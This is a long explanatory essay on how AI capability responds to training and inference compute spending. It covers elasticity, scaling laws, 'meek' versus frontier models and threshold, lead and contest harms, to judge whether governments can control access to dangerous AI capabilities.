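# How AI capability responds to compute spending, and whether access to advanced AI can be controlled

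## Why the return on compute spending bears on who can obtain dangerous AI

Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) make their systems more capable largely by spending more on computing power, or compute. The return on that spending is the resulting gain in capability. Governments care about this return because some capabilities are dangerous, and few officials would want thousands of people to have a system that can guide an amateur through making a pathogen or break into computer networks unaided. If only enormous spending can produce such a system, a handful of organisations will own one, and a state can license and inspect them. But licensing them achieves little if many others can build a system nearly as capable on a modest budget.

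### Compute, and what a frontier training run costs

An AI model like the one behind ChatGPT is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, which computers adjust bit by bit until the model predicts its training data well. Each adjustment takes many additions and multiplications, which are counted in floating point operations, or FLOP. A model's training compute is the total number of these operations. Our World in Data's *Notable AI models*, a chart based on figures from the research group Epoch AI, includes both the long first phase of training and the later fine-tuning in this total, and counts a multiplication followed by an addition as two operations. Compute can also be measured in the dollars spent on it, which makes it easier to compare what different buyers can afford.

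A developer pays for training compute once, to make the model. Anyone who then runs the model pays for inference compute. A single answer is cheap, but the total cost grows with the number of users and with how long the model works on each problem. Training and inference overlap somewhat, since reinforcement learning, a late phase of training in which the model attempts tasks and its successes shape its parameters, consists largely of running the model. The distinction still matters for control because anyone who obtains a finished model pays only for inference.

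The cost of a training run is the number of operations it requires, divided by the number a chip performs in an hour, multiplied by the hourly price of that chip. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) uses Nvidia's H800 as its standard chip, which has a peak speed of 9.89 × 10^14 operations per second. The paper assumes that the chip runs at 15% to 35% of that peak during the main phase of training and costs $1.50 to $3.00 per hour.

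Our World in Data estimates that training OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, took about 9.4 × 10^26 operations, the highest estimate for any model so far. At 25% of its peak speed, a chip performs about 8.9 × 10^17 operations an hour, so the run needs a little over a billion chip-hours, which would cost $2.4 billion at $2.25 each. Depending on the assumptions, the cost ranges from $1.1 billion to $5.3 billion.

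OpenAI probably trained on newer chips than the H800, which lowers the figure. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) estimates that chip performance per dollar has risen 49% a year since 2023, roughly doubling as Nvidia's Blackwell generation took over. Epoch's cost estimates, which Poleg's *The price of the frontier* charts up to July 2026, are lower still. They put the most expensive run at hundreds of millions of 2023 dollars, roughly ten times the cost of GPT-4. But that chart stops before GPT-6 Astra, covers only some models, and spreads the chips' purchase price over their working life instead of using rental prices. A reasonable estimate for the largest run of 2026 is $1 billion to $2.5 billion, though the true cost could be lower or higher. In 2024, Epoch AI forecast that the largest runs would cost more than a billion dollars by 2027.

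The final training run is also the smaller part of what a developer spends. Developers also pay for experiments, synthetic data and models they never release. Denain and Wu estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024, and only about a tenth of that on the final runs of released models. Staff are a further expense, which Epoch AI's 2024 work put at 29% to 49% of a model's development cost. Developers also have to pay for serving users. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI committed to about $50 billion of compute for 2026. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter alone.

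### Elasticity

In economics, elasticity is the percentage by which an output changes when an input changes by 1%. If a gardener uses 10% more fertiliser and picks 2% more tomatoes, the elasticity is about 0.2. In AI, the input is compute spending and the output is capability. The response is elastic if capability grows by a larger percentage than spending (an elasticity above 1) and inelastic if it grows by a smaller percentage (below 1).

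The simplest formula with a constant elasticity is

Y = k × C^e

where Y is capability, C is compute, e is the elasticity and k is a constant that sets the units. To compare two budgets, divide one capability by the other. The k drops out, and what remains is the ratio of the two budgets raised to the power e. Ten times the compute therefore multiplies capability by 10^e.

| Elasticity (e) | Tenfold compute multiplies capability by | Compute needed to double capability |
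|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.26 | 1,024 times |
| 0.5 | 3.2 | 4 times |
| 1 | 10 | 2 times |

The formula assumes that capability can be measured on a scale where "twice as capable" is meaningful, and that e is the same at every budget. Both assumptions need justification. Whether e is above or below 1 also matters less than the terms "elastic" and "inelastic" suggest. An elasticity of 0.5 counts as inelastic, yet an actor with a hundredth of the money would have only a tenth of the capability.

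### Scaling laws

Measurements of real models usually come in another form. A scaling law is a fitted formula that relates a model's performance to the compute, data and size that went into its training. For compute alone, the general form is

L = A × C^(-a) + L0

L is the loss, the model's average error when it predicts, say, the next word of a text. L0 is the part of the loss that no amount of compute can remove, because language is partly unpredictable. The rest, A × C^(-a), is the reducible loss, where A sets its size and a sets how quickly compute reduces it. Each tenfold increase in compute multiplies the reducible loss by 10^(-a), so it always removes the same fraction. If one tenfold increase removed a fifth of the reducible loss, the next would remove a fifth of what was left and cost ten times as much. Most discussion of diminishing returns in AI stems from this pattern.

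The exponent a is a kind of elasticity, since it gives the percentage fall in reducible loss for a 1% rise in compute. It is not the same as e, because prediction error has no fixed relationship to the ability to do something dangerous. A small fall in loss may come with a large jump in what a model can do, or with no visible change.

### The simple argument, in both directions

One argument is that control is feasible if capability responds strongly to compute, because the most dangerous systems would then belong to the biggest spenders, who are few and conspicuous. Using a billion chip-hours in a hundred days takes more than 400,000 chips running day and night, and the largest known data centre holds the equivalent of 1.5 million H100s (the H800's sister chip). Few companies supply the chips, too. *Compute is a Strategic Resource*, an essay from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy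 (IAPS), puts Nvidia's share of the AI chip market at 80% to 95% and the Taiwanese firm TSMC's share of advanced logic chip production at about 90%. A single Dutch company, ASML, builds the most advanced machines TSMC needs. A state that wanted to know who was training what could therefore monitor large data centres and the chip supply, much as it can monitor nuclear plants and their scarce fuel.

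If capability instead responds weakly to compute spending, a tenth or even a hundredth of the money buys nearly the same system. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, projected this kind of return for AI that writes computer programs. Raising the computing budget from $10 million to $100 million lifted the share of programs that passed their tests from about 65% to about 75%. A billion dollars would reach only about 80%, and a trillion only 90%. With returns this weak, inspectors would have to follow thousands of buyers, many with no more chips than fit in a room. *Towards Responsibly Governing AI Proliferation* (2024) describes such a world, in which capabilities spread beyond the compute-intensive frontier and regulators see less of them. It argues that policy should turn to algorithms, data and decentralised computing instead. On this reading, weak returns would let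 many actors obtain dangerous AI, and controls could not stop them.

CSET's numbers are weaker support than they look. A pass rate cannot exceed 100%, so it flattens near the top even if the model's abilities keep improving. CSET also noted that users had already beaten the projected rates by applying existing models more inventively. It saw early signs that diminishing returns were slowing the growth of the largest training runs, but those signs were misleading. Epoch AI estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, and training costs 3.5-fold.

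Growth in compute spending is evidence that companies value the resulting gains in capability, but it doesn't prove that the gains are large. Companies would keep paying for a small edge if it brought in most of the customers.

### What the argument takes for granted

Both halves rest on three premises that often go unstated: that danger depends on how far a smaller spender's model lags behind the best one, that every actor must train its own model, and that costs don't change.

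The frontier developer's lead over smaller spenders matters where attackers and defenders both use AI. An intruder with a good model for finding software flaws gets little from it if defenders have already used a better model to find and patch them. But help with making a pathogen is as harmful after somebody releases a better model as it was before. A capability like this, whose harm becomes possible mostly at a fixed level of performance, is a threshold capability, and elasticity is much less informative about it. If reaching that level takes $1 billion of compute, someone with $100 million falls short whether e is 0.1 or 1, though narrowly if e is 0.1 and badly if e is 1. CSET makes a related point when it allows that small improvements in performance might "unlock" risky capabilities. So even if returns to compute are low, very few actors could hold such a capability for a while.

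The premise that everyone must train their own model fails when a finished one gets out. A developer may publish the parameters for anyone to download (an open-weight model), a thief may steal them, or a rival may train a cheaper model on the expensive one's outputs (distillation). In the first two cases, somebody else has paid the billion-dollar training bill and the new holder pays only for inference. Even an actor who trains from scratch can skip many of the experiments that frontier developers run. Denain and Wu reason that if most spending goes on finding out what works, a competitor who learns the answer could repeat the result for a fraction of the original cost. Their evidence is thin, and only one of the two smaller Chinese companies they examined fits the argument. MiniMax put 22.6% of its research and development compute into final runs, a higher share than OpenAI's, as one would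 expect of a firm that can skip experiments, whereas Z.ai put in 12.3%, close to OpenAI's share.

The cost of reaching a given level of AI capability falls over time. According to IAPS, DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from late 2024, matched 2023's GPT-4 at roughly a tenth of the training cost, through better algorithms and better chips. To compare models from different years, analysts use effective compute, which is the compute spent multiplied by the gains from better algorithms and data. A method that reaches the same result with half the operations doubles effective compute on the same chips. Efficiency growth is the factor by which the effective compute that the same money buys increases each year, and it combines hardware and algorithmic gains. The hardware gain alone, which Epoch puts at a factor of 1.49 a year, would cut the cost of a $1 billion training run to about $670 million after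 a year. The price of using AI has fallen faster. *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026) found that the cost of a given level of performance on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill had dropped about 13-fold a year since 2023.

Falling costs also help the largest spenders. *What Increasing Compute Efficiency Means for the Proliferation of Dangerous Capabilities*, an analysis from the Centre for the Governance of AI, includes a diagram of this effect. By the time a smaller company reaches a dangerous capability, the largest investor has reached a more dangerous one. If the first capability is dangerous once it passes a fixed threshold, the investor's lead is of little help, because that capability has still spread. In *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation*, a study for the research institute RAND, Sytsma (2026) uses an economic model to argue that as the cost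 of reproducing a capability falls, more actors find it worth acquiring, and controls weaken even if policy stays the same. Export controls and rules on renting chips then only delay the spread for a limited period, which Sytsma would use to build defences and guard the other inputs an attacker needs. If Sytsma is right, an assessment of whether access can be controlled should estimate for how many years.

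### A billion-dollar example

Suppose a dangerous capability first appears in a model whose final training run cost $1 billion in compute, a plausible price for a frontier run in 2026. Three smaller spenders have $100 million, $10 million and $1 million for a training run. MiniMax and Z.ai, which each spent roughly $30 million on final runs in the year that Denain and Wu examined, would fall between the $100 million and $10 million spenders. A start-up or a well-funded criminal group might be able to spend $1 million.

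The table shows the budgets at a single date, with everyone using the same methods. The chip counts are based on a price of $2.25 per chip-hour and a 100-day training run. Capability is scaled so that the billion-dollar model scores 100.

| Compute budget | Chips for 100 days | Capability if e = 0.1 | If e = 0.5 | If e = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | 185,000 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| $100 million | 18,500 | 79 | 32 | 10 |
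| $10 million | 1,850 | 63 | 10 | 1 |
| $1 million | 185 | 50 | 3.2 | 0.1 |

An owner of 185 chips has half the capability of an owner of 185,000 if e is 0.1, but only a thousandth if e is 1. The simple argument therefore depends on which value of e is closer to the truth, and that varies with the capability in question.

Working that out for a real capability starts with choosing a measure, because e has no value until Y has a unit. The next step is to estimate the return to training compute, and then the return to inference compute, which can bring a cheaper model closer in capability to a more expensive one. The rate of efficiency growth then determines when $100 million, $10 million and $1 million will buy what $1 billion buys today. Those dates apply only to actors who have to pay, so the ways of copying the capability need checking before anyone relies on the dates. Those answers are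 needed before it is useful to ask how far the nuclear comparison applies and which control suits the time available.

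## Choosing how to measure capability

A model trained with ten times the compute of another can be 1.6% better or 43% better, depending on the unit used to measure capability. The elasticity of capability with respect to compute also depends on the unit, so a claim that AI responds strongly or weakly to compute is incomplete without it. The choice of unit also affects whether a big spender's lead seems to shrink or grow over time.

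### One pair of models, several units

*Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson, 2025) uses a scaling-law exponent a of 0.155 for language models. With that exponent, ten times the compute reduces the reducible loss, the avoidable part of prediction error, by about 30%, because 10^(-0.155) is about 0.70.

Hardly anyone cares about prediction error for its own sake. To convert it into a success rate, Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, treat an answer as a string of tokens, the word fragments in which a language model writes. Loss is the average of −ln(p), where ln is the natural logarithm and p is the probability that the model gave to the correct token. Leaving the irreducible part aside, a model with reducible loss R gets a typical token right with probability e^(-R). If an answer takes T tokens and a single mistake spoils it,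 then

accuracy = e^(-R × T)

When mistakes are rare, the error rate is approximately R × T, so it falls in proportion to the reducible loss. A 30% reduction in that loss lowers a 5% error rate to about 3.5%.

This derivation is rough, since real tokens depend on one another and many wrong ones do no harm, but the formula's shape fits real results fairly well. In *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025) used the same formula with R × T written as a power of compute (C), which gives −log(accuracy) = A / C^α. They tested it on twelve benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) in general knowledge, mathematics and code, first subtracting the score that guessing would earn on multiple-choice tests. They fitted the formula to smaller training runs and predicted the accuracy of runs with up to 6.7 times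 as much compute, with an average error of about two percentage points. Predicting a loss-like measure first, and then accuracy from that measure, gave errors roughly three times as large because the errors of the two steps compounded. It is therefore better to measure a capability directly, where possible, than to infer it from loss.

To get an elasticity from two models, divide the logarithm of the capability ratio by the logarithm of the compute ratio:

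e = ln(Y2 / Y1) / ln(C2 / C1)

The success rate has risen from 95% to 96.5%, a relative increase of 1.6%, so e is about 0.007. By this measure, extra compute barely improves capability.

Now give the same two models a long job in which every step has to go right. A model that gets each step right with probability p finishes n steps with probability p^n. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn this around to find the longest task that a model completes with a chosen probability s:

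n = ln(s) / ln(p)

At 95% success per step, a model gets through 13.5 steps half the time. At 96.5% it gets through 19.3, which is 43% more. The elasticity in this unit is 0.155, over twenty times the previous figure. It equals the loss exponent because −ln(p) is R × T, and task length is inversely proportional to −ln(p). The gain looks larger measured this way, but doubling the task length, like halving the error rate, still takes nearly ninety times the compute.

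The formula assumes that accuracy stays constant from step to step and that the model never corrects itself. Sinha and colleagues tested models on a task in which they look up the number attached to each word in a list and keep a running total. Nearly all the models were almost perfect on the first step. When they had to answer without reasoning first, even the best fell below 50% within 15 steps, and the larger models lasted much longer than the small ones. Accuracy also fell as the task went on, because models made more mistakes after seeing their own earlier ones. Models that reason before they answer did not show this decline. Real task lengths may therefore respond to compute more or less strongly than the formula implies.

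When a measure has a ceiling, its elasticity depends on the starting score. If the smaller model had succeeded only 5% of the time, the same 30% cut in loss would have raised the success rate to 12%, and e would be 0.39. CSET's projected pass rates have the same ceiling, which makes them weaker evidence of low returns.

### Ratings and indexes

Competitive games use a different kind of scale. The Elo system, which chess federations use, gives each player a rating such that the difference between two ratings predicts who will win. Underneath the rating is a quantity called strength, written γ:

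chance that i beats j = γi / (γi + γj)

Elo rating = 400 × log10(γ)

In *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model*, Neumann and Gros (2022) used AlphaZero, a method in which a program learns by playing against itself, to train about two thousand agents to play Connect Four and Pentago, a five-in-a-row game. In both games, strength grew as compute to the power 0.55, so ten times the compute multiplies strength by 3.5, a gain of 220 Elo points. The gain differs in other games. For the board game Hex, Jones (2021) found about 500 points per tenfold increase in compute in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, and *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (2022) reports 242 in chess and 246 in Go.

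In Connect Four, the elasticity of playing strength with respect to compute is 0.55. With ten times the compute, an agent's chance of beating a previously equal opponent rises from 50% to 78%, an elasticity of 0.19. Elo ratings have no meaningful elasticity, because their zero point is arbitrary. A gain of 220 points is 22% for a player rated 1,000 and 11% for one rated 2,000, though it improves their chances against equally matched opponents by the same amount. Jones set perfect play at zero, which gives every weaker agent a negative rating and makes percentage changes meaningless. Temperatures in Celsius and Fahrenheit have the same problem. A rise from 10 to 20 degrees Celsius is an increase of 100%, but the same rise in Fahrenheit, from 50 to 68 degrees, is an increase of 36%.

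The Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on about fifty benchmarks into one number per model, also has an arbitrary zero. OpenAI's GPT-5 first scored 2.7 on the index and now scores 150, because Epoch AI changed the scale. With an index like this, people can report at most the points gained per tenfold increase in compute. Even that figure is meaningful only if a point represents the same amount of improvement everywhere on the scale. *general capability and capabilities generally have no good y* (2026), an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that a point need not do so, because the spacing of the points comes from the curve that the index's designers assumed.

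The essay raises a harder objection, which applies even to measures with a true zero, such as task length in human working time. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 could complete tasks that take people 293 minutes with 50% reliability, and its successor, Opus 4.6, could do the same for tasks that take 719 minutes. If capability were proportional to task length, that one version update would have been a bigger advance than everything from the first computers to Opus 4.5. The essay suggests that the time people need for a task grows exponentially with its difficulty. In that case the logarithm of task length would be the better scale, and there would again be no meaningful elasticity.

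That seems right for "capability" in general, and nobody has found a way around it. But control doesn't require a general measure, because it is particular harms that matter, and these have their own units, such as the number of networks broken into or the number of people able to make a pathogen. If a harm grows in proportion to task length, it is reasonable to use task length as the measure, whether or not a longer task is "really" proportionally harder.

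Here is capability at the four budgets from the billion-dollar example, measured in several units. For illustration, the figures assume that the loss exponent is 0.155, the $100 million model fails 5% of steps, and game strength follows the Connect Four exponent.

| Training budget | Success on one step | Steps completed half the time | Elo relative to the $1 billion model | Chance of beating it |
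|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | 96.5% | 19.3 | 0 | 50% |
| $100 million | 95.0% | 13.5 | −220 | 22% |
| $10 million | 92.9% | 9.5 | −440 | 7% |
| $1 million | 90.1% | 6.6 | −660 | 2% |

A model that cost a thousandth as much as another will seem nearly as good to an official who compares them on single steps, but close to useless to one who expects them to be used against each other.

### Whether a large spender's lead lasts

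Those figures hold for a single date. Gundlach and colleagues ask what happens afterwards to a "meek" model, meaning one that a developer trains anew each year on a constant budget, while the frontier developer's budget keeps growing. Both benefit from better hardware, which multiplies effective compute by 1.4 a year (g_h), and from better algorithms, which multiply it by 2.8 (g_a). Only the frontier developer also increases its investment, by a factor of 3.57 a year (g_i). The paper gets this number by dividing a fivefold yearly growth in training compute by the hardware gain, and it is close to Epoch AI's estimate for training costs. If both start with compute C0, the gap in loss after t years is

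gap = A × [(g_h × g_a)^t × C0]^(-a) − A × [(g_h × g_a × g_i)^t × C0]^(-a)

The meek developer's effective compute grows 3.9-fold a year and the frontier developer's 14-fold. As a result, the meek model's reducible loss falls by 19% a year and the frontier model's by 34%. This opens a gap between them at first. But after a few years the frontier model has little reducible loss left, so the gap closes as the meek model's loss keeps falling.

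The table shows this calculation for the paper's starting budget of $1,000, which paid for a leading model in about 2017. Losses are percentages of the reducible loss at the start. The last column shows the results of the task-length formula for the same two models.

| Years | Frontier budget | Meek model's loss | Frontier model's loss | Gap | Frontier task length as a multiple of the meek model's |
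|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1,000 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | $3,570 | 80.9 | 66.4 | 14.5 | 1.2 |
| 3 | $45,500 | 53.0 | 29.3 | 23.7 | 1.8 |
| 5 | $580,000 | 34.7 | 12.9 | 21.8 | 2.7 |
| 10 | $336 million | 12.0 | 1.7 | 10.4 | 7.2 |
| 15 | $195 billion | 4.2 | 0.2 | 4.0 | 19 |

Setting the derivative of the gap to zero gives the moment when it peaks:

t = ln[ ln(g_h × g_a × g_i) / ln(g_h × g_a) ] / (a × ln g_i)

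With these values, the peak comes at 3.3 years. Murray's article for MIT Sloan, *The rise of smaller 'meek models' could democratize AI systems*, gives roughly five. The result doesn't depend on the starting budget, but it is sensitive to the loss exponent. With an older estimate of 0.057 for the exponent, Gundlach and colleagues put the peak at about ten years.

A spender who is already behind has used up part of that time. Growing by a factor of 3.57 a year, the frontier developer would have needed 1.8 years to get from $100 million to $1 billion. If the smaller spenders in the billion-dollar example never raise their budgets, the $100 million spender would therefore fall further behind in loss for another year and a half before starting to catch up. The $10 million and $1 million spenders would already be past the point where the gap is widest.

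Because loss isn't the same as ability, Gundlach and colleagues repeat the analysis in two other ways. One uses MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic and professional knowledge. They fit an S-shaped curve that relates a model's score to its loss, and use it to compare the frontier and meek models. Their scores start out equal, diverge, and then converge again. For tasks that require several correct answers in a row, the researchers raise the score to the power of the number of answers, and the frontier model's advantage lasts longer. The size of that advantage is less reliable. No model in their data scored above 80%, so the fitted curve is capped there, and the chance of five correct answers in a row can't exceed 0.8^5, or 33%.

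The alternative is a hypothesis test in which an ideal observer reads ordinary text and decides which of two models predicts it better, accepting a 5% risk of error. The expected number of tokens the observer needs is 2.65 divided by the gap in loss. For the models in the table, this is about 13 tokens when the gap is widest and about 79 after fifteen years, so the models become harder to tell apart. But these figures depend on the text being a random sample. According to the paper, the observer could tell the models apart sooner with specialised text. This matters because someone seeking help with a weapon would be interested in very specialised text.

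Gundlach and colleagues call the data from real models inconclusive. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, models that cost $0.50 to $1 per million tokens to use caught up quickly with the best available. When the researchers instead sorted models by number of parameters, a crude stand-in for training compute, the gap seemed to stay constant or grow. In their theory, the gap for models with seven billion parameters is widest around 2027, but they observed the widest gap in 2023 and 2024.

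They also limit their claim to models that learn to predict a fixed body of human text. A model that learns by reinforcement, or from data it generates itself, can go beyond that text, and they say they are unsure what happens then. Frontier developers now train this way as well, so the uncertainty applies to much of current AI.

### Measures with a ceiling and measures without one

The last column of the table grows as the gap in loss shrinks. In year 15 the loss gap is a sixth of what it was in year 3, yet the frontier model completes tasks 19 times as long. Fogelson and colleagues, including all three people who wrote the 2025 paper, set out to identify which measures show a shrinking gap and which show a growing one.

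They consider any smooth measure P that never falls as effective compute rises. The measure is *meek* if, for every starting compute C0 and every pair of yearly growth factors b > a > 1,

P(b^t × C0) − P(a^t × C0) → 0 as t grows

The developer with the faster-growing compute then ends up with no advantage. Any other measure is *mighty*, even if the gap settles at a constant size instead of growing forever.

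Every measure with a ceiling is meek. A measure that never falls as compute grows and can't pass a ceiling must level off towards some highest value M. Both developers' compute grows without limit, so both of their models approach M and the difference between them approaches zero, however much faster one budget grows. Test scores, success rates and win rates can't exceed 100%, so they are all meek. Loss is also meek once its sign is flipped so that higher is better, because it can't go below its irreducible part.

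Measures without a ceiling are meek only if they grow extremely slowly, and the dividing line is log log C, the logarithm of the logarithm of compute. To see why, follow the logarithm of each developer's compute. In the long run it rises in proportion to time, and at the growth rates of Gundlach and colleagues the frontier developer's is about 1.93 times the meek developer's. Suppose performance is proportional to log C. Being 1.93 times as far along is then worth more every year, and the gap grows without end. Suppose instead that performance is proportional to log log C. Taking another logarithm turns "1.93 times as much" into "0.66 more", and the gap stays at 0.66 forever. If performance eventually grows more slowly than log log C, even that constant gap shrinks away. (The theorem also requires the growth to settle into a steady pattern.)

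Log log C rises by the same amount each time a developer squares its compute, C, going from 10^13 operations to 10^26 and then to 10^52. Almost nothing that people measure grows this slowly without eventually stopping, so the practical test is whether the measure has a ceiling.

Chess shows both kinds of measure. In 1997 IBM needed a specialised machine, Deep Blue, to beat the world champion Garry Kasparov. In 2009 a program running on a mobile phone won a tournament in Buenos Aires with nine wins and a draw. Anyone who wants to beat a human has long had enough computing power, and more adds little because the chance of winning can't exceed 100%. But chess engines continue to improve, and a developer who wants to beat the other engines can still benefit from more compute.

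Fogelson and colleagues draw the same contrast with two software engineers who may be using the same two AI models to write code for the same project. One checks the code every few hours and wants it to be right each time. She will find it increasingly hard to distinguish models with different budgets. The other wants to leave the model alone for as long as possible at a tolerable risk of error, and he will keep noticing the difference between a cheap model and an expensive one.

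### How far the theory can be trusted

These theorems describe a limit, which may be far off. If the table were extended to year 20, the frontier developer would have to spend over $100 trillion on a training run, which nobody will do. Fogelson and colleagues show that the classification still holds if budgets grow as a power of time instead of exponentially, although convergence takes longer. If investment stopped growing altogether, the ratio between the budgets would stay fixed. The frontier model's task length would then remain a constant multiple of the other model's, while the gap in success rates would still close.

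Meanwhile the gap may widen, and it widens for longer on harder tasks. Fogelson and colleagues illustrate this with data from METR, an organisation that measures the length of tasks AI models can complete. They assume that a meek model follows the same trend as the frontier from early 2023, at 55% of the speed. Under their assumptions, the difference in success rates peaks at about 34 percentage points in the second half of 2026 for one-hour tasks, and at about 47 points around the end of 2027 for four-hour tasks. They call these figures stylised, and the dates deserve little weight. Still, a government that considered only the theorem might give up on controls just when the biggest spenders are furthest ahead.

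The theory also assumes that everyone shares in better hardware and algorithms. Frontier developers can keep their methods secret, which would slow the meek developer down. Fogelson and colleagues reply that convergence still happens as long as some progress spreads. This is true, but we can't tell from it whether convergence would take five years or fifty.

Contests present a deeper difficulty, because they reward rank. If a contract goes to whichever model scores highest, the frontier developer wins it every year, even when its model is better by a hair. Fogelson and colleagues accept that their definitions don't cover such cases, since the outcome depends on the capabilities of several players and not on one developer's compute alone. Where luck plays some part, the formula for winning chances takes over:

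chance that i beats j = 1 / (1 + (Cj / Ci)^α)

Here only the ratio of the two budgets matters, and if it keeps growing, the richer side's chance of winning approaches certainty. An absolute limit on skill can prevent this. Neumann and Gros found that their Connect Four agents improved steadily until they came within ten Elo points of perfect play, after which more computing power did not help. But hacking and political argument have no known equivalent of perfect play.

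### Telling a threshold from a lead or a contest

Three kinds of harm each need a different measure of capability. A threshold harm becomes possible once a model reaches a fixed level of capability. A lead harm keeps growing as the model becomes more capable. A contest harm depends on how the model compares with an opponent's.

To find out which applies, an analyst can first state the harm as something that could be counted, such as "a person without training produces a working pathogen" rather than "helps with biology". The next step is to imagine that the attacker's model stays the same while everyone else's improves. If the harm shrinks, it is a contest, and the analyst should measure the attacker's chance of success against the defence the attacker will actually meet.

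If the harm stays the same, the next question is how much it would grow if the attacker's model improved far beyond the point at which the harm first becomes possible. Harm that would barely grow indicates a threshold, for which the useful numbers are the cost of reaching it and the year in which smaller spenders can afford it. Harm that would keep growing with the model indicates a lead, which needs a measure with a true zero and no ceiling, such as the length of an operation or the number of targets. Elasticity is most informative in this case. Many dangers will contain more than one of the three, and it is better to measure each part separately than to average them.

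**Biological misuse.** Guiding an untrained person through the production of a known pathogen is close to a pure threshold, unless better models elsewhere lead to vaccines or treatments in time. Fogelson and colleagues list this among the capabilities that many developers on fixed budgets may eventually reach. The threshold need not be sharp. Suppose the work takes 20 steps and the model has to get every one right. With the step accuracies of the billion-dollar example, the $1 billion model succeeds 49% of the time, the $100 million model 36%, and the $1 million model 12%. Even 12% is dangerous when the product is a pathogen, so whoever sets the threshold must say what success rate is too high. By contrast, the harm from designing something worse than any known pathogen grows with the designer's ability, so the frontier developer's lead matters there.

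**Cyberattack.** Breaking into a well-defended network is mainly a contest, since defenders use AI too. The relevant opponent is that network's defender, who may not have access to the best model. Fogelson and colleagues point out that the two sides may also need different skills, since the attacker looks for flaws while the defender has to repair them and detect intruders. Repeated attempts also help the weaker side. With the illustrative exponent used earlier, a $100 million model beats a $1 billion model 22% of the time, but over ten independent attempts it wins at least once 92% of the time. Other parts of the danger are thresholds, such as exploiting a known flaw in systems that nobody updates or automating a phishing campaign. The number of targets an attacker can handle at once is a lead, and it depends heavily on the computing power available for running the model.

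**Persuasion.** The share of listeners who change their minds can't exceed 100%, which suggests that cheap models will eventually persuade about as well as expensive ones. That share is the right measure for a fraudster who talks to one victim with nobody there to object, and such fraud is best treated as a threshold. In an election, campaigns compete for votes, and a small advantage can decide the result. If one campaign keeps the same model while its rival gets a better one, the first campaign's effect on the vote declines. A test in which a model argues unopposed would miss this decline, so the test would have to pit a cheap model against an expensive one in front of the same voters and count how many each wins over.

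## Estimating what extra training compute buys

Estimating an elasticity means comparing models that differ in training compute and fitting a line through them. Taking logarithms of the formula Y = k × C^e gives

ln Y = ln k + e × ln C

so on a chart with two logarithmic axes the models should lie along a straight line, and the slope of that line is e.

To estimate the effect of compute, some researchers train a series of models with the same recipe, changing only the scale. Others collect models that developers have already released and use statistics to separate the effect of compute from that of other differences. Training a series isolates compute better, but few people can afford to do it near the frontier, and most such experiments measure only prediction error. Studies of released models cover larger systems and more useful abilities, but their data are messier.

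### Prediction error

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues at OpenAI published an early and influential estimate in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020). They trained models with up to 1.5 billion parameters on up to 23 billion tokens of web text. Loss was proportional to compute to the power −0.050 across eight orders of magnitude. Their formula has no term for irreducible loss, so halving the loss takes 2^(1/0.050) = 2^20, or about a million, times the compute. They noted that the curve must flatten eventually, but saw no sign of this in their data.

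Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models at DeepMind, with up to 16 billion parameters. They described the loss of a model with N parameters and D tokens of training data as

L = 1.69 + 406 / N^0.34 + 411 / D^0.28

The 1.69 is the irreducible loss. The second term is the error that comes from having too small a model, and the third is the error from having too little data. Training takes about 6 × N × D operations, so a developer with a fixed budget has to trade size against data. Under the best split, both terms shrink at the same rate as the budget grows. Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, work out the resulting exponent for compute, the same 0.155 that Gundlach and colleagues use:

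a = (0.339 × 0.285) / (0.339 + 0.285) ≈ 0.155

Halving the reducible loss therefore takes about 90 times the compute (2^(1/0.155)). A re-analysis by Epoch AI, which corrected small errors in the original fit, raises the exponent from 0.155 to 0.178, which reduces the required increase to about 50 times.

The exponent applies only to developers who split their compute well between model size and training data. For a tenfold increase in compute, Kaplan and colleagues recommended making the model 5.5 times as large and using 1.8 times as much data. Hoffmann and colleagues recommended increasing both equally, by about 3.2 times. To test this, they trained Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, with as much compute as DeepMind had used for Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters and was trained on about a fifth as much data. Chinchilla outperformed Gopher on nearly every test and beat it by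 more than seven points on MMLU, a test of knowledge.

The million and the 90 are so far apart because they refer to halving different things. If only part of the loss is reducible, then

elasticity of total loss = 0.155 × (reducible loss / total loss)

At a total loss of 3, the reducible part is 1.31 and the elasticity is 0.068. Pearce and Song confirmed this with a simulation. They restricted Hoffmann's curve to models as small as Kaplan's, counted parameters as Kaplan had, and fitted a formula without a floor. The exponent was 0.066 to 0.069, close to the 0.057 they take as Kaplan's figure.

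With Gopher's budget of 5.8 × 10^23 operations, Hoffmann's formula gives a loss of 1.92, of which only 0.23 is reducible. Ten times the compute would cut the reducible part by 30% but the total loss by only 3.5%. No amount of compute could halve a loss of 3, because 1.5 is below the formula's floor of 1.69.

Later studies show the same split. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) surveys published exponents, and nearly all the fits without a floor give about 0.05. For GPT-4, the exponent is 0.067 without a floor and 0.120 with one. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) reports that leaving out the floor changes the exponent for model size by nearly a factor of two in the Pythia family of models. The exponent for reducible loss is more meaningful, but estimating it requires a precise value for the floor, which nobody can measure directly.

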